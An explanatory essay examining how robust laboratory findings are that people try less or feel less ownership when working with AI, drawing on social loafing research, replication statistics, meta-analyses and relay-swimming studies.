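# How robust are laboratory findings that people try less, or care less, when they work with AI?

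## What the experiments claim and what would make the claims robust

Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to run experiments on people who share a task with a robot or a language model (a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text on request). Several report that people tried less, lost interest, or felt that the result was less their own. The idea comes from earlier research on social loafing in human groups, which means that people put less effort into a task when their work is pooled with others' than when they do it individually.

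If people try less when they work with AI, human oversight, meaning people checking, approving or stopping what an AI system does, is weaker than it looks. Suppose a machine misses 5 faults in every 100, and a person working alone catches 80% of faults. If that person is just as careful when checking after the machine, and the machine's misses are no harder to spot than other faults, 1 fault in 100 gets past both. If the person relaxes and catches only 60%, 2 get past, though the records still show two checks on every item. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people relax in this way when they inspect circuit boards after a robot.

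### Five outcomes that can move separately

A headline about people "slacking off" beside AI may rest on any of five measurements.

- Observed effort is what a researcher can record a person putting in, such as minutes spent or the share of an image inspected. Many studies instead ask people to rate their own effort, and the ratings need not agree with a recording.
- Performance is the quality of the result, such as the share of faults a person finds.
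- Intrinsic motivation is interest in and enjoyment of a task for its own sake. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire.
- Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own.
- Felt responsibility is how far a person thinks an outcome is theirs to answer for.

Only observed effort and performance are direct evidence of whether a human check works. A bored inspector can still find every fault, and an engineer who feels no ownership of a design may be its harshest reviewer. Losing interest or ownership becomes a problem for oversight if it later reduces effort or performance, and showing that it does requires separate evidence.

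*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the outcomes can differ within one experiment. Its 800 online participants had 15 minutes and 15 case documents to prepare for a negotiation over food aid to a refugee camp. One group worked without AI, and three had AI help in forms ranging from a plain chat window to a ready-made analysis. A language model then scored how much of the relevant material each person's written answers covered, using criteria that two working negotiators had drawn up. People with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on coverage and felt 0.42 standard deviations less ownership of the preparation (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average). Their ratings of their own mental effort and their sense of controlling the work did not detectably differ from those of people without AI.

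A headline writer could use that one dataset to report that AI makes people better prepared, that it makes them feel less connected to their work, or that it leaves their effort unchanged. The last claim would be the weakest. Ma and colleagues asked participants to rate their own effort but did not measure it directly, and the two group averages they give for effort during preparation are 6.17 and 6.55 on a 7-point scale, which leaves little room for a difference to show. One of the three questions in their ownership score asked whether participants felt responsible for the content, so the score combines ownership with felt responsibility. Of the 1,712 people who entered the study, 800 finished and qualified for the analysis, and completion rates ranged from 45% to 55% across groups. The final groups looked similar in age, education and the other recorded characteristics, but they may have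 differed in ways that nobody measured.

The other outcomes can also change independently of one another. In the circuit-board study, Cymek and colleagues detected no difference in recorded effort or felt responsibility between people who worked behind the robot and people who worked alone, yet the people behind the robot found fewer of the faults it had missed. Neither experiment measured intrinsic motivation, which could also change independently, since people can skimp on tasks they enjoy and work hard at dull ones for the pay.

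In at least one setting, these feelings seem to affect what people do. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, asked 470 people to reflect on their past year. Some then wrote three personal goals, while others received three goals that a language model had drafted from their reflection. The model's goals scored 2.26 standard deviations higher on a standard checklist for well-formed goals (specific, measurable and so on), but the people who received them felt less ownership, by 1.38 standard deviations. Two weeks later, 46.6% of them had acted on two or more goals, compared with 72.8% of those who had written their own. In the researchers' statistical model, ownership accounts for part of that gap. This is suggestive, but the experiment randomised who wrote the goals, not how much ownership people felt, so something else about receiving goals from a machine could have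 lowered both ownership and action. Personal goals are also an unusual product, since they are worth nothing unless their owner carries them out. Whether low ownership makes people worse at checking an AI's output is a separate question.

### Repeating a study, and the results that never appear

A direct replication repeats a study with the same procedure and new participants, mainly to check whether the result was a fluke. For the negotiation experiment, it would use the same documents, interfaces and questions with another 800 people. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure, mainly to see whether the idea holds beyond one set-up. For instance, a study could ask whether nurses feel less ownership of handover notes that they write with AI.

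Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, distrust this division. They define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim, and they point out that many conceptual replications don't meet this definition. Researchers credit the theory when such a study succeeds, but when it fails they conclude that the new procedure was unsuitable or that they have found a limit to the effect. Several conceptual replications can therefore look like strong support even though no result would have counted against the claim. Nosek and Errington think close repetition is most useful where theory is still too vague to predict which changes of procedure matter, and the theory about effort when working with AI seems to be that vague. Close repetition is hard here, though, because the AI product that participants used may be gone within a year or two.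 A repeat with a more reliable model is a direct replication only if the model's reliability doesn't affect the result, and there are good reasons to think reliability matters.

External validity is whether a result holds for people, tasks and settings other than those in the study. A finding can replicate and still lack it. Ma and colleagues recruited from an online panel, and about half of their participants had never negotiated anything. Repeating the experiment on the same panel would not show whether the result holds for an aid worker who has to face the camp commander the next morning.

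Publication bias is the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones. Preregistration means publishing hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, which stops researchers from choosing the hypothesis after seeing which comparison worked. This matters here because testing five outcomes gives chance more opportunities to produce a positive result. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Suppose an experiment measures all five outcomes, AI affects none of them, and the five tests are independent. The chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A team that wrote up only that outcome could publish an effect that doesn't exist.

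### How big an effect is, and how many people it takes to see it

Researchers usually report the size of a difference as d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. (Ma and colleagues report g, which is d with a small correction for sample size.) This puts a 7-point questionnaire and a count of missed faults on the same scale. By a common convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these labels are arbitrary. He recommends a more intuitive translation, the chance that a random person from the higher-scoring group scores above a random person from the other group.

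If working beside an AI lowered effort by d = 0.44, a randomly chosen person working alone would try harder than a randomly chosen person working with AI in about 62 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. This assumes that scores in both groups follow a bell curve. (The formula is Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.) A difference of this size would matter to an organisation with thousands of inspectors, but it would be of little help in predicting what any one of them will do.

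An effect of that size is also easy to miss. *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared* (Lehr, 1992) gives a rule of thumb that a study needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% threshold. For d = 0.44, that is 16/0.1936, or about 83 per group and 166 in all. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so d = 0.22 requires about 330 per group.

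Small studies can miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. With 20 people per group, a true effect of d = 0.44 reaches significance only a little more than one time in four, so a null result is weak evidence that there is no effect. Cymek and colleagues, for example, chose a sample large enough to detect large differences between their groups, but they could easily have missed smaller ones. With 20 per group, a difference also has to be at least d = 0.64 in the sample to be significant. Any significant result will therefore overstate a true effect of 0.44, usually by half or more. If journals favour significant results, the average published effect will then be too large, even if every researcher is honest.

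### The base rate from 274 repeated claims

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026, published in Nature) provides the best available evidence on how much this matters in practice. With funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, several hundred researchers tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of psychology, economics, business, education, political science and sociology. They preregistered the replications, had them reviewed in advance and used the original materials where they could. The samples were large enough that the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting the original effect if it was as big as reported.

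About half of the findings held up, with replications giving a significant result in the original direction for 55.1% of claims, or 49.3% of papers when each paper counts equally. For about 40% of papers the replication found no significant effect, and for about 10% it found a significant effect with a different pattern. The success rate was 49.0% for psychology papers and 47.2% for business papers, which include research on management and behaviour in organisations. An earlier tally by Nosek and Errington of six smaller efforts found a similar rate, with 90 successes out of 190 claims.

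The figure of "about half" depends on how one defines success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Under the most generous criterion, a claim succeeds if an effect remains when the old and new data are pooled, which favors claims whose original result was strong. Under the strictest, the original effect must fall inside the replication's margin of error, so a replication can fail even if it finds a larger effect than the original.

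The change in effect size is perhaps more informative than any pass rate. The median correlation (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications. For an experiment with two equal groups, these correspond to a d of about 0.52 and 0.20. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group would score higher 64 times in 100 with the original effect and 56 times with the replicated one. By Lehr's rule, the sample needed to detect the effect rises from about 60 per group to about 400. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project picked only positive claims, which are more likely to overestimate an effect by chance. The literature also favours positive claims. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of all claims were statistically significant.

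This suggests, as a starting point, roughly even odds that a large and careful repeat of a new, unreplicated finding about people and AI would find a significant effect in the same direction. The effect would probably be much smaller than the published one. If a reported d of 0.44 shrank in the same proportion as the project's medians, it would fall to about 0.18, and a study would need about 500 people per group to detect it reliably.

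The base rate is only a starting point. The project covers papers up to 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and includes no experiments on working with AI, which could turn out to be more or less replicable than the rest of social science. The average also hides differences between studies, such as sample size. The ownership result from Ma and colleagues compares 181 people without AI to 619 with it, which gives a margin of error of about 0.17 standard deviations either way. A study with 20 people per group has a margin of about 0.6, so its estimate could shrink much more in a replication. The project also left out null results, which some experiments on people and AI report, so the base rate doesn't show how far to trust them.

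Tyner and colleagues caution that a single failed replication may be a fluke or may have changed something that mattered, and that a successful one shows that a result recurs but not that the original researchers explained it correctly. The second caution matters for research on effort beside machines. Suppose several laboratories confirm that people catch fewer faults when they inspect after a robot. The cause might be social loafing, or it might be automation complacency, which means checking a machine's output too little because it has been reliable so far. The fault counts could be the same in both cases, but the remedies would differ. Making each inspector's own contribution visible might help against loafing, but it would do much less for someone who has learned, from hundreds of correctly marked boards, that the robot is usually right.

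## Social loafing in the laboratory

Research on social loafing began with Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who had men pull on a rope attached to a force gauge. In his results, published in 1913, groups pulled harder than individuals, but not in proportion to their numbers. According to the figures that psychologists usually quote, two people pulled with 93% of the sum of their separate pulls, three with 85% and eight with 49%. *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a teaching chapter by Schimmel and Daniel, recounts that Ringelmann attributed the shortfall to poor coordination. People on a rope pull at slightly different moments and in slightly different directions. They may also try less, and the two effects can't be separated by measuring only the total force.

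Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann effect*, separated lost effort from poor coordination. They first repeated the rope pull with real groups and saw a similar decline, to 91% of individual force with two people, 82% with three and 78% with six. Then they blindfolded each participant and led them to believe that up to five others were pulling on the same rope, when nobody else was. These sham groups had nothing to coordinate, so any drop had to come from the participant. People pulled at about 90% of their solo force when they thought one other person was pulling, and at about 85% when they thought two or more were. Real groups of six fell only a little lower, so most of the loss seems to have been lost effort.

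Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many hands make light the work*, introduced the term "social loafing" and tested it with noise instead of rope-pulling. They asked male students to shout or clap as loudly as they could for a few seconds, alone and in groups, and measured the sound. In groups of six, each person produced 40% of what he produced alone. In a second experiment, 36 students wore blindfolds, and headphones that played a recording of people shouting, so they couldn't tell whether anyone else was making a noise. When they shouted alone but believed one other person was shouting with them, they reached 82% of their solo level. When they believed five others were, they reached 74%. In real pairs and groups of six, the figures were 66% and 36%.

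These numbers allow a rough division of the loss. If students tried equally hard in real and sham groups of six, reduced effort brought output down to 74%, and everything else (voices peaking at different moments, sound waves partly cancelling) roughly halved what remained (0.36/0.74, or 49%). Lost effort was therefore the smaller part of the shortfall in shouting, unlike in rope pulling, but a drop of about a quarter is large when it comes only from a belief about who else is shouting. Lost effort is also the part that could carry over to checking documents or inspecting scans, where there are no sound waves to cancel.

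The same students shouted both alone and in groups, so they could have been saving effort for the solo trials. Harkins, Latané and Williams (1980) tested this in *Social loafing: Allocating effort or taking it easy?* by having some people perform only in groups and others only alone. Those in groups still made less noise.

A year later, in *Identifiability as a deterrent to social loafing* (1981), the same three psychologists varied what students believed about the measurement. Students who thought the experimenters could record each voice separately shouted about as hard in groups as alone. Students who thought nobody could ever pick out their voice held back both alone and in groups. This suggests that loafing depended on evaluation potential, meaning whether anyone could identify and judge a person's own contribution, rather than on merely being in a group.

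These experiments are elegant, but they mostly tested small groups of American students making noise that had no practical use. Later researchers had to explain when people loaf and when they don't.

### The Collective Effort Model

Karau and Williams (1993), in *Social loafing: A meta-analytic review and theoretical integration*, proposed the theory that most researchers in the field still use or extend. The Collective Effort Model holds that people work hard in a group only as far as they expect their effort to bring about an outcome they value. It adapts an older account of motivation at work, in which three beliefs multiply:

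motivation alone = E × I × V

E (expectancy) is how strongly a person believes that trying harder will make them perform better. I (instrumentality) is how strongly they believe that performing better will lead to some outcome. V (valence) is how much they value that outcome, which may be money, praise, or the knowledge that they did well. Because the terms multiply, a person has no reason to try if any of them is zero.

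Working in a group breaks the middle term into three:

motivation in a group = E × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × V

Working in a group adds links at which motivation can fail, because a person's performance has to improve the group's performance (I₁), the group's performance has to lead to an outcome for the group (I₂), and that outcome has to bring something to the individual (I₃).

Suppose a clerk checks invoices for a bonus, and each belief has an invented value between 0 and 1. When the clerk works alone, E and I are both 0.9, so motivation is 0.81 times the value of the bonus. The clerk then joins three colleagues who check the same invoices for a shared bonus. E, I₂ and I₃ are still 0.9, but the clerk expects the others to catch most errors anyway, so I₁ is 0.5. Motivation falls to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.36 times the value of the bonus. The clerk's work has become a redundant contribution, which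 means it duplicates what a partner has done and the result hardly depends on it. If each colleague checked different invoices, I₁ would rise to nearly 1 and most of the lost motivation would return.

The model also allows for an effort gain, in which someone works harder in a team than alone. If the clerk cared two and a half times as much about the team's result as about a private one, the product would rise to 0.91, above the solo figure. The clerk could also work harder with an unreliable partner because the clerk's own checks would become decisive, an effect psychologists call social compensation.

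Each link suggests a different experiment. Making individual work visible should reduce loafing because it restores the connection between people's performance and what they get out of it. Loafing should also shrink when contributions are unique, when the task matters to people, and when they expect their partners to do badly. But nobody can observe these beliefs directly. Unless experimenters measure them, a theorist can explain an unexpected result by supposing that participants valued the task more, or trusted their partners less, than assumed.

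### What 163 results add up to

Karau and Williams tested the model against existing research with a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. They collected 78 studies with 163 comparisons between individual and group work. In the table, a positive d means that people tried less in the group.

| Results included | Average d |
|---|---|
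| All 163 | 0.44 |
| After removing outliers (39% of results) | 0.24 |
| Researchers predicted loafing | 0.76 |
| Researchers did not predict loafing | −0.01 |
| Only solo work could be evaluated | 0.59 |
| Both solo and group work could be evaluated | 0.08 |
| Tasks that people valued highly | −0.10 |
| Each person's contribution was unique | 0.03 |
| Laboratory studies | 0.47 |
| Field studies | 0.25 |
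| People's own reports of their effort | 0.11 |

The overall average of 0.44, which later papers tend to quote, is a poor guide to any particular situation because the results varied far more than chance would explain. Karau and Williams had to discard the most extreme 39% of the results, about 64, before the rest were consistent with one another, and the average then dropped to 0.24. With so many outliers, it makes more sense to think of loafing as several different effects than as one effect with some stray measurements.

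Most of the variation fits the model. The average effect was 0.59 when experimenters could judge people's solo work but not their share of the group's, and 0.08, close to nothing, when they could judge both. Loafing also almost disappeared when each person did something that nobody else in the group was doing, and on tasks that people valued highly the average effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Karau and Williams also list culture and expectations about co-workers among the strongest influences. Loafing was weaker in East Asian samples than in Western ones, and people did not loaf when they expected their partners to perform poorly.

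The effect in the field (d = 0.25) is a little over half the laboratory figure, but this gap is harder to interpret because field studies also differ from experiments in the tasks, the pay and how well people know one another. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues argue in *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains* that heavy reliance on laboratory experiments helped make loafing look nearly inevitable.

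People reported a drop in effort of only 0.11, a quarter of the overall average, either because they didn't notice their loafing or because they didn't want to admit it. This is a problem for any study that measures effort by questionnaire, including the negotiation experiment by Ma and colleagues. If people loafed in that experiment as they do in human groups, a rating scale would probably not have detected it.

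Karau and Williams introduced the model in the same paper as the summary of past results that it explains, so its good fit deserves some caution. A stronger test came almost thirty years later in *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021), a preregistered meta-analysis of 622 effects and 320,632 people. It combined the research on loafing with a separate line of research on effort gains. Its predictions came from an extended version of the Collective Effort Model, and several held. Whether people tried more or less in a team depended on how dispensable their own contribution was, whether they could compare themselves with teammates, and whether anyone could evaluate their work.

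Two of Torka and colleagues' results conflicted with the 1993 findings. They found no overall effect of teamwork on effort, and the meaningfulness of the task made no reliable difference, although they had predicted that it would. They also found that people's self-reports reflected increases in effort during teamwork but not decreases.

The averages of 0.44 in 1993 and about zero in 2021 need not contradict each other, because each depends on which situations researchers chose to study. The average will be high if most studies involve anonymous shouting, and lower if they also include teams in which every member is indispensable. Working in a group has no single effect on effort, so neither average measures one. The findings about which conditions affect loafing are more durable, and the conditions with the best support are whether a member's effort is dispensable and whether it can be evaluated.

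### How much of the effect is publication bias?

Karau and Williams also found that effects averaged 0.50 in journals but only 0.05 in unpublished documents. If those documents are representative of the studies that journals never printed, the overall loafing effect might be very small.

The overall average depends on how much weight unpublished results receive. Journal results averaged 0.50 and unpublished results 0.05, so by a rough calculation, an overall average of 0.44 implies that journal results carried about 87% of the weight. If unpublished results had carried half the weight, the average would have been about 0.28. Nobody knows what proportion of loafing experiments went unpublished. The unpublished documents may also have differed in other ways, such as using weaker procedures or including more conditions in which nobody expected people to loaf.

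Later studies found smaller effects than earlier ones. Karau and Williams attributed this to a change in research questions, though the same pattern is common when the first reports of a finding are overestimates by chance. Early researchers wanted to show that loafing exists, so they built situations to bring it out. Later researchers looked for ways to prevent it, and conditions that prevent loafing produce effects near zero, which lower the average. If so, the overall average of 0.44 underestimates loafing in the standard situation, where work is pooled and anonymous. The figures for predictions fit this account. The average effect was 0.76 where researchers expected loafing and −0.01 where they didn't, and a mixture of about 58% and 42% gives the overall average.

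But publication bias would also produce these figures. If a researcher predicts that people will loaf when their work is anonymous but not when it is identifiable, a journal is most likely to accept the paper if the results match both predictions. Experiments in which people loafed in both conditions, or in neither, are harder to publish. This selection can inflate the average effect and also make loafing seem to vary across conditions as predicted. A close match between prediction and result may therefore mean that researchers understood loafing well, or that the results that didn't match went unpublished. Comparing only the standard anonymous conditions over the years would help to distinguish these explanations. If those effects shrank too, a change in research questions could not be the whole explanation.

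Preregistration stopped Torka and colleagues from choosing their moderators after seeing the data, but it could not recover experiments that the original researchers never wrote up.

### Has anyone repeated the core experiments?

The best protection against this kind of selection is a direct replication that is preregistered, published whatever the result, and ideally run in several laboratories. Searches have found no such replication of the sham-group experiments. The FLoRA Replication Atlas (*Has this study been replicated?*) is a public collection of more than 4,400 original findings, with the outcomes of attempts to repeat them. Neither Ingham and colleagues nor Latané and colleagues appear among the 64 entries in its list of *Studies published in the 1970s*, and none of the 83 entries in *Studies published in the 1980s* is about social loafing.

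The missing record does not count against the effect, because according to the atlas it means only that nobody has indexed a replication attempt. Many laboratories have observed some form of social loafing, and Ingham and colleagues were themselves repeating Ringelmann's work. But almost all of these studies predate preregistration, and many changed the task as well as the participants, so the central claim is neither confirmed nor refuted by present standards.

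*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016), one of the newer experiments on social loafing, reports that average individual effort in the largest groups was roughly 30% below that of people working independently. The researchers measured effort by counting each person's actions and crediting each action with the average time that type of action took across all workers. A person who spent longer than average reading teammates' work before each step would get no credit for the extra time, so the measure could record some careful work as loafing.

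The most relevant of these experiments concern double inspection, in which two people check the same item. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, as a radiologist does when reading mammograms. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. Cymek, who also led the circuit-board study, recorded how long they searched and how much of each image they covered.

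In the first experiment, the second inspector did not see what the first had marked. Each person's work duplicated a partner's and was harder to evaluate than solo work, so Cymek predicted that both inspectors would loaf. There was no sign of loafing. The pairs spent more time, covered more of the images and found more targets than people working alone, though they also raised more false alarms. The theory's prediction failed, but this is only weak evidence against the theory, because an experiment with groups of about 20 would usually fail to detect a true effect of 0.44.

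In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks. They searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors did, but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. This may not be loafing, since someone who can see where a colleague found a target has less left to look for and may sensibly stop sooner. The risk is that a hurried second look at the unmarked parts of the image adds little protection against what the first inspector missed. Even so, the pairs found more targets than people working alone.

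Earlier experiments that Cymek reviews had broadly similar results. In a simulated chemical plant, people who received a highly reliable partner's quality ratings cut their own checking substantially, while people who could not see a partner's ratings did not. In a document-checking study, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors if the first reader had been very reliable, but not if the first reader had been less reliable. In one experiment where two people monitored an automated system at the same time, they loafed so much that together they cross-checked no more of its decisions than one person alone.

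The Collective Effort Model can account for all of this, because people's own work becomes dispensable when they can see a reliable partner's results. But learned trust in a source that is usually right can also account for it, and that doesn't require a group.

### Three related findings that researchers did retest

Loafing lacks a modern direct test, but similar claims about effort offer a comparison. The most sobering case is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. Like loafing, it rested on many short laboratory tasks. In *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control*, Hagger, Wood and colleagues (2010) combined the published studies and found an average effect of d = 0.62, well above the figure for loafing.

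The first multi-laboratory replication, in 2016, cast doubt on the ego-depletion effect, but critics objected that its procedure was uncommon in depletion research. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues therefore asked specialists which tasks best represented the theory. Thirty-six laboratories then each used one of two procedures. In one, participants crossed out the letter "e" in a text under easier or harder instructions, then tried to solve impossible geometric puzzles while researchers timed how long they persisted. In the other, participants wrote a story with or without difficult restrictions, then answered questions that required careful estimation.

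Among 3,531 participants, the effect was d = 0.06 and not significant. The data were four times as likely under no effect as under a hypothesis centred on 0.30. Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of participants under rules they had set in advance. This was more than they expected, so they also analysed everyone. The effect was then 0.08 and significant, and the evidence was about equally balanced between the two hypotheses. Both estimates were around a tenth of what the meta-analysis had indicated.

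Earlier studies had reported that the strength of depletion depended on people's general self-control, their beliefs about willpower and how readily they act on decisions. None of these moderators made a difference in the 36 laboratories, although people who reported more fatigue did seem to show a larger effect. A literature can therefore contain a detailed account of when an effect occurs even if the effect is close to zero. This is the main reason not to treat the orderly pattern in the 1993 table as proof that its numbers are right.

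An even older finding has replicated better. In 1898 Norman Triplett reported that children wound a fishing reel faster when competing with another child than when alone, an early example of social facilitation, in which other people's presence improves performance. His evidence was weak, since he analysed only 40 children's results by eye, and a later statistical reanalysis found little sign of the effect. McHugh, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *A replication of Triplett's 'social facilitation experiment'*, built a new apparatus and tested 445 Irish schoolchildren, each twice alone and twice alongside another child. A journal had accepted their plan before they collected any data. The children averaged 58.4 seconds alone and 55.0 seconds together.

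The true benefit of company may be smaller than those 3.4 seconds. Every child took the first turn alone and the last turn together, so the shared turns benefited more from practice. On the second turn, when half the children worked alone and half together, the averages were 58.1 and 56.7 seconds, a gap of 1.4 seconds. On the third turn, the gap was 0.8 seconds. McHugh and colleagues suggest that the boost from competing carried over into the next solo turn, and they still find an effect after allowing for the order of turns in their statistical model. The finding therefore replicated, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

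Social facilitation and social loafing are compatible, though they look like opposites. In the reel experiment, each child had a separate marker, so anyone could see who was ahead. In a sham rope pull, each person's effort seems to be hidden in a group total. One prominent theory attributes facilitation to people expecting others to evaluate them, an expectation that the loafing experiments remove.

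The third case is whether effort is contagious. Desender and colleagues reported in 2016 that people concentrated harder when the person beside them had a difficult task than when that person had an easy one. Mazza, Voorrips and colleagues, including Desender, repeated the experiment exactly with 176 people and then in a more demanding form with 120 (*Is Mental Effort Exertion Contagious?*, 2025). Both times, the person whose task changed in difficulty adjusted their effort as intended, but their neighbour's effort did not change with it. When the team reanalysed the original data with a more robust statistical model, the effect disappeared there too. They suspect that the order of easy and hard blocks in the first study had produced it.

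Three cases, not chosen at random, are too few to estimate a success rate. But they show that a finding's age and the number of papers supporting it don't reliably indicate how robust it is. Triplett's study of 40 children got the direction of the effect right, while a large literature on depletion suggested an effect about ten times too big.

### Meta-analyses and large replications

Meta-analyses tend to report larger effects than multi-laboratory replications, in which many teams run a shared, usually preregistered, procedure and combine their data. Ego depletion is an extreme example. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) compared meta-analyses with multi-laboratory replications for 15 psychological phenomena and found that the meta-analyses gave effects about three times as large. They blamed publication bias and flexible analysis, and concluded that meta-analysis is of limited value.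 Statistical corrections for publication bias did not close the gap, which they took as a sign that the corrections don't work well.

Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reply that this reasoning assumes its conclusion. The corrections may have failed, or they may have worked and left a gap with some other cause. To find out, they assumed the worst possible publication bias, excluded every significant result in the expected direction, and averaged the rest. A preference for significant results in that direction could not explain why the remaining studies were published.

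For the 13 phenomena where this was possible, the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17. In 62% of cases, even the deliberately pessimistic estimate was higher than the large replication's. Publication bias could account for much of the gap in these fields, but apparently not all of it.

The test assumes, as Lewis and colleagues acknowledge, that journals and authors select on significance alone. If near misses get published but flat zeros do not, the remaining studies are also too favourable, and the true effect could be smaller than the worst-case estimate. Still, they have evidence that small differences in method are another cause. When two of them repeated an experiment on how people learn categories, they first got d = 0.17, against 1.49 in the original. After they removed a few small differences in method that should not have mattered in theory, the effect rose to 0.71.

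Standardising a large replication may also make the task less suitable at some sites. One of the 15 phenomena was the claim that imagining a pleasant meeting with a member of another group makes people more willing to have a real one. In the original study, British students imagined meeting a British Muslim. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites kept Muslims as the other group, although the sites were in nine countries and prejudice against Muslims probably differs between them. A researcher designing the study for one country might have chosen another group. A shouting task could have the same problem if students find it fun in some places and mortifying in others.

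Lewis and colleagues also found that phenomena with larger effects in the meta-analyses tended to have larger effects in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72. Their best-fitting line predicts the replication effect as 0.80 times the meta-analytic d, minus 0.18. For loafing, with d = 0.44, it predicts 0.17. Dividing 0.44 by three gives 0.15. Both are close to the 0.18 obtained by applying the shrinkage in the 274 replicated claims. The line is a loose guide because it is based on only 15 points. For ego depletion it predicts 0.32, but Vohs and colleagues found 0.06.

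These forecasts are based on an average over many kinds of group work, so they may be too low for the situation where theory and past results most strongly predict loafing. Starting from the 0.59 or 0.76 for that situation, the same line predicts 0.29 or 0.43. A careful replication of the sham-group experiment might therefore find anything from almost no effect to one as large as the famous average.

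Repeating the shouting experiments would take fairly few participants. Comparing separate groups would take about 700 people in each to detect an effect of 0.15 reliably. But in the shouting experiments each person served as their own comparison, which removes most of the differences between loud and quiet people. If a person's solo and group efforts correlate at 0.8, about 140 participants would be enough. Each would need to shout both while believing that only the total counts and while believing that the experimenters can hear each voice, so that the result tests evaluation potential as well as loafing itself. Recruitment may be the hardest part, because psychology students may have already read about the experiment in a textbook.

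## Effort in teams outside the laboratory

Relay races let researchers compare how people perform alone and in a team without staging an experiment. At a swimming championship, many athletes swim 100 metres individually and the same distance in a relay, usually within a day or two. They use the same stroke in both swims, officials time both to the hundredth of a second, and the athletes care about the result. The main physical difference is the relay start, and researchers disagree about how much time it saves.

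### The same swimmer, alone and in a relay

In a 2012 study, Joachim Hüffmeier, Stefan Krumm and two colleagues compared the individual and relay times of 199 professional freestyle swimmers at Olympic Games, World Championships and European Championships. *No Myth far and wide* (Hüffmeier and Krumm, 2018) restates the findings. Swimmers who went first in the relay were as fast as in their individual race. Those in positions 2 to 4 were faster in the relay if their team had a good chance of a medal, and the gain was largest in the last position. Swimmers whose teams had no real chance of a medal showed no gain in effort.

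The 151 swimmers with a good chance of a medal made small gains, of d = 0.040, 0.045 and 0.107 at positions 2, 3 and 4. Hüffmeier and Krumm also give d = 0.74 for the rise across positions, but they converted that figure from the test statistic for the trend, so it reflects how consistent the rise was and does not mean that anyone swam three-quarters of a standard deviation faster.

They attribute this to later swimmers feeling harder to replace. Every leg counts equally towards the team's time, but the last swimmer has no teammate left to make up for a bad swim. In an earlier study, adolescent club swimmers said that the later a poor swim came in the relay, the less their teammates could make up for it. This fits the Collective Effort Model, though the adolescents' answers can't show that the same feeling made Olympic swimmers go faster.

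Two economists, Neugart and Richiardi (2013), saw a similar pattern and interpreted it in nearly the opposite way. *Sequential Teamwork in Competitive Environments* analysed 302,576 performances from about 7,000 events of every standard between 1972 and 2009. The median swimmer was 16 years old. Swimmers in the first position were 0.21% (about 0.12 seconds) slower in the relay than alone, and the last swimmers did best relative to their own individual times. Neugart and Richiardi concluded that early swimmers were free-riding, leaving some of the work to their teammates.

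Neugart and Richiardi's theory treats a relay as a contest between two teams of two, in which one member acts first and the other responds. Suppose that, given the prize and the burden of effort, a team does best with 25 units of effort in total. The second member then supplies whatever the first does not, which is 15 units if the first puts in 10 and all 25 if the first puts in nothing. Because the first member's effort never improves the team's chances, the first member does nothing. When they assumed instead that each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the one before, the first member did some work, but still less than the second.

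The same arithmetic implies that people who come last don't always work hard. If the first member had already put in 25 units, the second would add none. This can't happen in a relay, where someone has to swim every leg, but it can happen when a person checks documents after a reliable machine. In Cymek's image-search experiment, the second inspectors stopped sooner when they could see their partner's marks.

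### Why the start correction decides the dispute

In an individual race, and on the first leg of a relay, swimmers have to stay still until they hear a signal. Later relay swimmers can watch a teammate approach and begin moving early, as long as one foot is still on the block when the teammate touches the wall. This flying start saves them several tenths of a second without any extra effort, so researchers have to correct for it before drawing conclusions about motivation.

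Skorski, Etxebarria and Thompson (2016), in *Breaking the Myth That Relay Swimming Is Faster Than Individual Swimming*, argued that swimmers record faster times in relays entirely because of the start. They examined 778 races by 166 elite men from 15 nations. Swimmers in positions 2 to 4 were clearly faster over 100 metres in relays than in individual races. But when the researchers added 0.73 seconds to these swimmers' relay times to correct for the start, they detected no difference at either 100 or 200 metres.

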